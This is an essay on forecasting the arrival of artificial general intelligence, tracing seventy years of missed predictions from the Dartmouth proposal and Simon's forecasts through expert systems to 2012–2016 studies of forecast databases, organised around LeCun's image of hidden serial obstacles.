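# Is the path to AGI a series of roadblocks? Forecasting its arrival after seventy years of missed dates

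## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Researchers have forecast its arrival, under various names, since the field began in the 1950s, and the early dates passed without it. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists this among several similar forecasts. But since 2022, AI has often reached milestones sooner than forecasters expected. How much to trust today's forecasts depends partly on why the early ones failed.

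In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, discussed the AI companion in the film *Her* on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). He thought it was way out of reach, and said he could name the first two obstacles to building it but did not know how many came after them. He usually compared the obstacles to a range of mountains in which researchers can see the nearest one but cannot tell whether another fifty stand behind it. He said this might explain why AI researchers had been too optimistic in the past, and gave the example of the General Problem Solver, an early program that was much less general than its name suggested. The first mountain, the one he was working on, was self-supervised learning, which meant getting machines to learn how the world works mostly by observing it, as babies learn by eight or nine months that objects fall.

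The worry predates the image. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on the "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is a step along a continuum that ends in AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. LeCun's position is milder. He told Fridman there was no question that neural networks could reason, since the brain is a network of neurons and can reason. In his view the road does lead to AGI, but nobody can say how long it is.

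### Four claims in one image

The mountain image combines four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

One is that the obstacles come in series, so researchers must clear one before they can clear, or even work on, the next. This matters for dates because delays in series add up. If the obstacles were independent, separate teams could work on them at the same time, and the wait would be only as long as the slowest one takes. LeCun did have an order in mind in 2019, when he called self-supervised learning a preliminary to the other ways of training a machine. But in September 2016, according to O'Reilly's page on him, *Yann LeCun*, he had called for breakthroughs in predictive learning, reasoning, attention and episodic memory (memory for particular events), which reads more like a list of parallel projects.

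Evidence for the series claim would be a history in which work on one problem stalled until another was solved. Many abilities improving together would be evidence against it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It contrasted "crashing waves", where AI abruptly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", where it improves continuously across a broad range, and found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. This is evidence against the view that progress stalls at one barrier and then jumps. It is weaker evidence about the whole path to AGI, because the study included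 only tasks that a language model could in principle address, and so could not detect an obstacle in physical work or anything else outside that set.

Another claim is that nobody knows how many obstacles remain. LeCun said he could not tell the number, which does not imply that it is large. Somebody who accepts only this claim should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, including early ones, since the mountain in view might be the last. The claim gains support if experts, working separately, write very different lists of what AI still lacks, or if the lists keep growing as researchers cross items off. It loses support if researchers cross items off for years without adding new ones.

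The image also implies that later obstacles stay hidden until earlier ones are cleared. That is a stronger claim than uncertainty about their number, because it means more study beforehand would not help. In LeCun's telling, the General Problem Solver fits this claim, because its builders ran into exponential growth in the computation needed for interesting problems. But people have named some obstacles long in advance. Mitchell notes that Dreyfus had already identified common sense as the "unexpected obstacle" that kept stopping progress, and LeCun's 2016 list is another case. It is debatable how much credit such lists deserve, since "reasoning" might turn out to be one problem or ten, and listing it in 2016 did not tell anyone how long it would take. A fair test would check whether the obstacles that actually held up the work were on lists people wrote beforehand.

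The last claim is that each obstacle needs a new idea rather than more computing power. The mountain image leaves this open, since a better-equipped climber might get over the same mountain by the same route, but LeCun's other remarks suggest that new ideas are needed. When Fridman asked whether a better memory could emerge with size, LeCun said that this was not clear, and that existing memory networks did not quite work when researchers scaled them up to hold all of Wikipedia. Brown University (2026) reported that by April 2026 he saw large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as essentially a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence.

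Evidence for the new-idea claim would be a method that stayed stuck however much data and computing power it received, and a different method that got past the same point. An old method that started working once it was large enough would be evidence against it. Mitchell describes a case close to this: deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s, and they became widely successful around 2010 because of huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Better training methods are ideas too, so the example is not clear-cut, but the central idea was decades old by then.

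AI researchers do not agree on how much different inputs contribute to AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked respondents to imagine the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues took the answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. They also suspected that some people had misread the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference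 or would have stopped all progress.

Of the four claims, this one probably matters most for near-term dates. Companies can plan purchases of computing power years ahead, unlike discoveries. Even if the obstacles are hidden, unknown in number and arranged one after another, a period of very heavy spending could clear several quickly if larger computers are enough to overcome them all.

### Other explanations for the missed dates

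Hidden obstacles are not the only way to explain seventy years of premature forecasts. At least four rival explanations deserve a test.

Early AI researchers may have failed because their computers were far too weak. They may have had some workable ideas, or might have found them by experimenting on larger machines. If so, the old failures were mostly due to hardware and are weak evidence about a period when hardware is plentiful.

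The forecasters may have been unrepresentative, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to enter the field and publish dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. If this selection effect explains the missed dates, the early forecasts would have been too soon even if research had met no unexpected obstacles, and forecasts by today's insiders need the same correction. One check would be to compare insiders' forecasts with those of people outside the field.

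Some predictions were too vague to judge. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Whether he was right depends on what "substantially" means, and critics and admirers will define it differently.

Finally, a system may work long before many people use it. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies and the public use it; and its effects become measurable across society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. The lag may be shorter for AI, since software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist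 who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. An observer who looks only at the economy might record the researcher's forecast as a failure.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and alongside hidden obstacles, but they call for different corrections to a present-day forecast. Weak hardware in the past is no reason to push today's dates later, but a surplus of optimists among forecasters is a reason to do so.

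### What counts as arrival

The definition of AGI at the start of this section covers only cognitive work, and only "most" of it. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition and concede that "most" leaves open which tasks qualify.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the largest surveys of AI researchers, sets a higher bar. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An earlier survey set an easier standard for HLMI, requiring machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so HLMI dates from different surveys are not always comparable.

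Transformative AI is identified by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI short of AGI might do that, for instance by automating scientific research. AGI might also exist for some years before causing such a change.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for that was 2116.

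The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say that they do not know the cause. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow deployment should not explain the gap. (The summary of the RAND review describes full automation of labor as requiring deployment, but the survey's wording rules that out.) In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway, and that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work. Respondents to the labor question had also first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. At least part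 of the gap seems to come from the questions rather than from beliefs about AI.

### How forecasters state a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities over a range of dates. For example, the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will not refute the forecast, because it gave that outcome a 90% probability.

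The median forecast is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, which is different from the most likely date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The most likely year is then the first one, because arrival in any later year also requires that AGI did not come sooner. But the total chance of arrival does not pass 50% until the fourteenth year. One headline could report the first year and another the fourteenth, and both could describe the same person's opinion.

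Groups have medians as well. In the spring of 2026, Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question concerns time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, and 2037 for the public.

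Some dates hold only if things go well, so they are not medians. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun said that if current theories work and there are "no big obstacles", researchers will know in six or seven years whether they are on a good path toward animal-level intelligence. His own mountain image implies that there will be obstacles, so a median would have to be later.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about seven in ten of them occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a strong calibration record on the questions it has settled. They add that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an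 unprecedented event.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If scientists had reached 5 of 50 similarly ambitious goals within twenty years of setting them (the numbers are invented), the base rate for the next such goal would be 10%.

Forecasting from a base rate means taking the outside view, while the inside view works from the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the weeks for plumbing, wiring and cabinets and get six. If they instead ask how long their neighbors' kitchens took, they are taking the outside view. The answer, ten weeks, includes delays that nobody planned for.

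LeCun's image is in effect a warning about the inside view, since a forecaster who adds up the visible mountains leaves out the rest. The outside view is weak because it depends on which past cases the forecaster picks for comparison. Someone who compares today's forecasts with those of the 1960s will expect another miss, while someone who compares them with those of 2022 may expect AI to arrive ahead of schedule. Sarma and colleagues doubt that historical analogies are much use for something as unprecedented as AGI.

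## 1956 to 1990: the first forecasts and what stopped them

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for ten people and two months. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, but they gave no date for human-level AI.

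Others soon did. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, traced many of the early forecasts to their original texts and concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The best-known forecasts from those years are these:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
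| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" before the century ends | 2000 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | 1990s | Missed |
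| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |

### The forecasts in context

Simon made the chess and theorem forecasts in a talk in November 1957. A journal printed the talk early in 1958, so sources give either year. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the talk, includes two more forecasts for the same ten years: critics would accept music written by a computer as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One could tell a hand-drawn O from an A, another found proofs in logic, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He extrapolated from these programs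 and from the speed of the research.

*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports a 1994 interview in which Simon held that all his predictions except the chess one had come true. That is generous to the theorem forecast, because a well-known case of a program settling an open mathematical conjecture, the decades-old Robbins problem in algebra, came only in 1996.

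Simon's "any work" sentence is often dated 1965. AGIRecord, an online tracker of failed forecasts, uses that date and counts the forecast as due in 1985. The 1965 date probably comes from Simon's book of that year, *The Shape of Automation*, which reissued his 1960 writings on management. A bookseller's summary of *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists both 1960 titles among the three subjects of the 1965 book. The sentence therefore dates from 1960, and the forecast was due in 1980.

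Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage has people keeping a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage even where machines are better at everything. In an example that Langlois quotes, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, so the executives handle the grievances. In a bolder passage from 1960, which Langlois also quotes, Simon wrote that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was not far off, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". He thought eyes, hands and legs would take much longer. The famous sentence seems to represent his view of mental work fairly.

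Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, revised his dates over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines would bring an explosive speed-up of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

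Good's reasoning in 1962 was almost the reverse of LeCun's mountain image, because he saw only one mountain, with only expense beyond it. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that.

The forecast in *Life* may not be genuine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and wrote that other researchers commonly asked for fifteen years instead. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, in which Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was profiling, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could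 roam the Moon for months when it could barely navigate straight corridors. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

Minsky recalled that his real view had been closer to McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find that remark in print before the late 1970s, so hindsight may have influenced Minsky's recollection. In 1977, McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years and added that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. This is an early statement of the claim that overcoming the obstacles requires new ideas before it requires money.

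### What other researchers expected

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll about when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie published the results as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). By Muehlhauser's percentages, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding).

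The median answer was therefore about fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further off than the thirty to forty years in almost all later surveys up to 2015. Sixty-three people answered the question, while her collection had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. On those numbers, the famous optimists are the outliers. People who state a date in public also tend to be more optimistic than those who answer a poll.

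The poll apparently had only five options, so someone whose own estimate was thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The date is a bigger limitation, because researchers had watched several programs stall by 1972. Although the poll is good evidence of opinion that year, it is poor evidence of opinion in 1958.

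For the earlier years there are only scattered statements. Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" and might never arrive. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate of 1980 for machines doing much militarily significant thinking on their own. He expected people and computers to work together in the meantime, for a period that "may be 10 or 500" years. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to write one down.

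So the early record is partly a product of selection, because people quote a few founders from a field that was more divided. The founders were still wrong, even though they knew the programs better than anyone. Most of the poll's respondents were wrong too, since even the fifty-year forecasts have passed their dates without AGI.

### Too many paths to search

In 1957, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw began the General Problem Solver, an attempt to solve many kinds of problem with a single method. The program compared its current situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and set a subgoal if it could not yet take that action. It could also work backwards from the goal to the steps that would have led there, according to *Allen Newell*, a chapter on Newell's career.

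The trouble was the number of possible paths. If each step offers 10 choices, there are 100 paths after two steps, 100,000 after five and 10 billion after ten. Researchers called this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checked 10,000 paths a second would need about twelve days for the ten-step problem and more than 300 million years for a twenty-step problem.

Faster computers help far less than knowing which choices to reject. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s. With that speed-up, the ten-step problem takes a third of a second, but the twenty-step problem still takes about a century. Sixty years of better hardware lets the program search between six and seven more steps in the same time. If the program could instead reject eight of the ten choices at each step, about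 a million paths would remain after twenty steps, and the slow computer in the first example would check them all in under two minutes.

Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher and said stored knowledge was the defense against it. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds from measurements of their fragments. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program's rules of chemistry and the fragment data cut the number to 22,366, and a count of one type of chemical group, from a second instrument, cut it to 1.

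Another of his examples was McCarthy's puzzle of whether thirty-one dominoes can cover the sixty-two squares left on a checkerboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries arrangements one by one will get lost, hopelessly so on a larger board. Someone who notices that the missing corners are the same color, and that every domino covers one square of each color, sees at once that it cannot be done. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such a way of seeing a problem.

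According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent the rest of his career on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, and thirty years later he was still working on them with a system called Soar.

Chess had encouraged the founders to expect an easier problem. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Computers eventually won through vastly greater speed and programs specialized for chess, and very little of that success carried over to other tasks. Michie thought people misjudged how hard tasks were because everyone is a grandmaster at walking and handling objects and has forgotten the practice it took. He observed that the computer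 that guided Apollo to the Moon needed only a few simple equations, while a robot sent to the tobacconist's would have to cope with locked doors, blocked stairs and weather.

### Machine translation and what a reader knows

Early translation projects relied on dictionaries and grammar, without any model of what the text was about. Michie called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for this reason, and borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, whose program could hold a typed conversation about toy blocks. In the example, city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", and "they" means the councilmen. If the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women, although the grammar is identical. A translator into French must choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", which requires knowing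 how councils and demonstrators tend to behave.

No dictionary holds that sort of knowledge, and it has no obvious limit. Michie wrote that removing ambiguity from a text could require anything its writers knew.

By 1963, Shannon thought first-rate translation would require machines to have some notion of meaning, and that the next step "may take some time and significant innovation". In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

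### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people usually solve problems by keeping a vague sense of the whole situation, tolerating ambiguity and noticing what matters without following explicit rules, rather than by running through possibilities. A program that lacks these abilities can do well on a small problem and fail on a larger one of the same kind. The first-step fallacy is a fallacy because a program can succeed in a simplified world without the ability that the real world demands, so its success doesn't show how much work remains.

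The number of possibilities in a search can multiply with each step, so a method that works at five steps may be useless at fifteen, which supports Dreyfus's argument. Muehlhauser at first expected little from a philosopher trained on Heidegger, but he concluded that Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers rarely answered the criticisms and often misdescribed them when they did.

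Dreyfus sometimes overstated his case. As Muehlhauser notes, he often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his argument applied only to computers programmed with explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and they learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules. Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess as well. He emphasized how badly programs played in 1965, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining enormous numbers of positions, a method nothing like the human way of playing he had described. He had good reasons to think that the methods of the 1960s would not produce general intelligence, but much weaker ones to think that no machine could match people on a task without working as people do.

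The British government got a similar verdict from the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill. According to McCarthy's review of Lighthill's survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, had asked him to assess the field. Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots, had disappointed, and he blamed mainly the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) prints his survey with comments by four other researchers, including Michie. The government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

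Michie's own article from the same year was more hopeful. He listed seven abilities an intelligent system would need, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures, and wrote that each now existed in some experimental program. He thought a primitive system with all seven was "not very far off". But he called inductive generalization, the ability to draw general rules from examples, the most interesting of the seven and the least understood.

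### Expert systems

Knowledge can reduce the amount of searching a program has to do, so researchers built expert systems, which supplied more of it in narrow fields. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", which a program then chained together. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988, DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions during the 1980s.

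People had to enter every rule into these systems by hand, and many experts cannot put what they know into rules. The programs were also brittle, meaning they failed abruptly in cases their authors had not foreseen. A program for diagnosing skin disease had no rule about cars, so it could diagnose measles in a rusty car if somebody answered its questions about spots.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. When the Japanese project ended in 1992, its engineers had built parallel computers for logical inference but had not reached the larger goals, such as machines that could hold an ordinary conversation.

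Douglas Lenat started Cyc at the American consortium in 1984 to address brittleness. Its staff set out to enter common sense by hand, for example that people stay dead after they die, or that a glass of water should be carried upright. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. The staff entered millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never knew enough for reading to replace their work.

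Few people in the boom were forecasting AGI, so its collapse is a poor example of a missed AGI date. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of something like HLMI from 1971 to 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computing power rather than from expert systems. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel that senior researchers held near the height of the boom to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

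### One obstacle or several?

Told in this order, the history fits LeCun's mountains quite well. Search blocked the General Problem Solver, and researchers got past that in some fields by adding knowledge. They found out how much work it took to write and maintain rules only after they had built large collections of them, and that left learning as the next problem.

The dates fit less well. Translation ran into the need for world knowledge by 1966, long before the expert-system boom, and vision and robotics were in difficulty at about the same time. The problem of learning was also visible before the others were solved. In a *Fortune* article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) quoted two researchers on the fact that people often cannot say how they recognize a pattern, and pointed out that programmers still had to specify it. Michie singled out learning from examples nine years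 later. These problems look more like symptoms of a shared weakness, which is that the programs relied mostly on what people had managed to write down for them.

Too little computing power was part of the cause, though opinions at the time differed on how large a part. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. If it could, the whole problem would have been a lack of ideas. Two decades later, he and the researcher Roger Schank told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would need new ideas in programming. Shannon thought in 1963 that researchers lacked both the computing power and the ideas. The largest simulated networks of nerve cells had a few thousand cells, against the ten billion he credited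 to the brain (the modern figure is 86 billion), and he said nobody would know how to connect ten billion if they had them.

Researchers already knew some ways to make a machine learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play far better than Samuel. Around 1960 Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify images. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind had serious limits, and funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. As Mitchell's history of deep learning suggests, larger networks needed better training methods, as well as data and fast chips that did not exist until much later. So there was probably one real sequence of roadblocks here, in which hardware and data had to improve before researchers could show what learning was worth. Many obstacles in language and vision that looked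 separate could not be overcome until learning worked well.

This matters for anyone who forecasts by counting obstacles. A careful researcher in 1973 might have listed translation, vision, common sense and learning, and allowed fifteen years for each, for a total of sixty. If most of the items depend on one of the others, that total is too long, even if each estimate is sensible. But that dependence would have been hard to see in advance. Michie was sure that only "knowledge-based systems" could solve machine translation. He was right that it needed knowledge, but the programs that eventually translated well acquired it by learning from large amounts of text.

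## 2012 to 2016: researchers study the record of failed forecasts

By 2012 there were enough forecasts of human-level AI for researchers to study them as data. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the institute by searching the literature from 1950 onward. It contained 257 predictions about AI, including arguments that machines could never think. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some sort of date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

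Few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some predictions were for AI below human level and others for AI beyond it, but he didn't adjust their dates because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range, which gives fifteen years, or a deadline, which gives thirty.

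The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. Since AGI can arrive only once, many of these forecasts must be wrong by decades.

About a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that forecasters favor dates close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. The cluster fits that explanation, but it would also appear if many forecasters honestly thought AI was about twenty years away.

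Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the idea were right, older forecasters should also predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (-0.017) between age and predicted wait.

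### The mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts

The best-known result of the 2012 paper comes from comparing 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts". Graphs of the two groups looked almost the same, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions putting AGI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that the experts added anything.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, using labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but not whether that person was an expert. The "expert authority" label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It was applied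 to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that somebody must have read the label as "this person is an expert", and he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was an error.

As a result, an AI researcher who argued from a model could count as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the doubtful Minsky quotation in *Life*, was classed as an expert. I. J. Good, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups, because the database held several predictions by each of them. Grace thought the label overlapped a good deal with real expertise, but too loosely to support a conclusion about experts. The comparison does suggest that people gave similar dates whether or not they explained them.

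AI Impacts, the research project Grace wrote for, sorted the forecasters by occupation instead. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates below for predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from a new count that Armstrong supplied for Grace's article.

| Group | Median date | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
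| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups are very small, with only 13 predictions since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 6 from each of the remaining groups. Still, both kinds of AI researcher seem to give much earlier dates than the "others". The researchers might know more or simply be more hopeful, so their dates aren't necessarily more accurate.

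The original claim is still repeated without its correction. In the RAND review of 2026, Sarma and colleagues write that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", and they do not mention the error that Grace had reported ten years earlier. The mistake is easy to make because the quoted words come from the abstract of the 2012 paper. Sarma and colleagues use the claim to support a broader point, that nobody can yet check how well calibrated AGI forecasts are. That point holds without the claim.

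### What is left of the 2012 findings

The finding that forecasts disagree widely still holds, since it does not depend on who counts as an expert. So does the negative result on the Maes-Garreau law. The finding that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead holds in a weaker form. In Armstrong's new count, every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

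The claim that current forecasts look like failed ones is less well supported. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed had waiting times similar to the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also reports that forecasts from before and after 2000 look much alike. But AI Impacts (2015) notes that most of these predictions came within twenty years of one another, so some similarity is unsurprising. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waiting times shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. So the oldest forecasts, which include the most famous failures, seem to have been more optimistic than later ones.

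The database also covers a narrow set of people. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), the study behind much of the early history above, Muehlhauser traced 46 of 65 individual forecasts to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors had compiled the database, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found rather different forecasts.

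Some skeptics are also missing from the record because they thought AI was impossible and so gave no date for it. Armstrong noted in his blog post *AI timeline predictions* that many skeptics held this view in the early decades. Before the 1990s, none of the dated forecasts predicted AI more than fifty years ahead.

### Lessons from famous predictions

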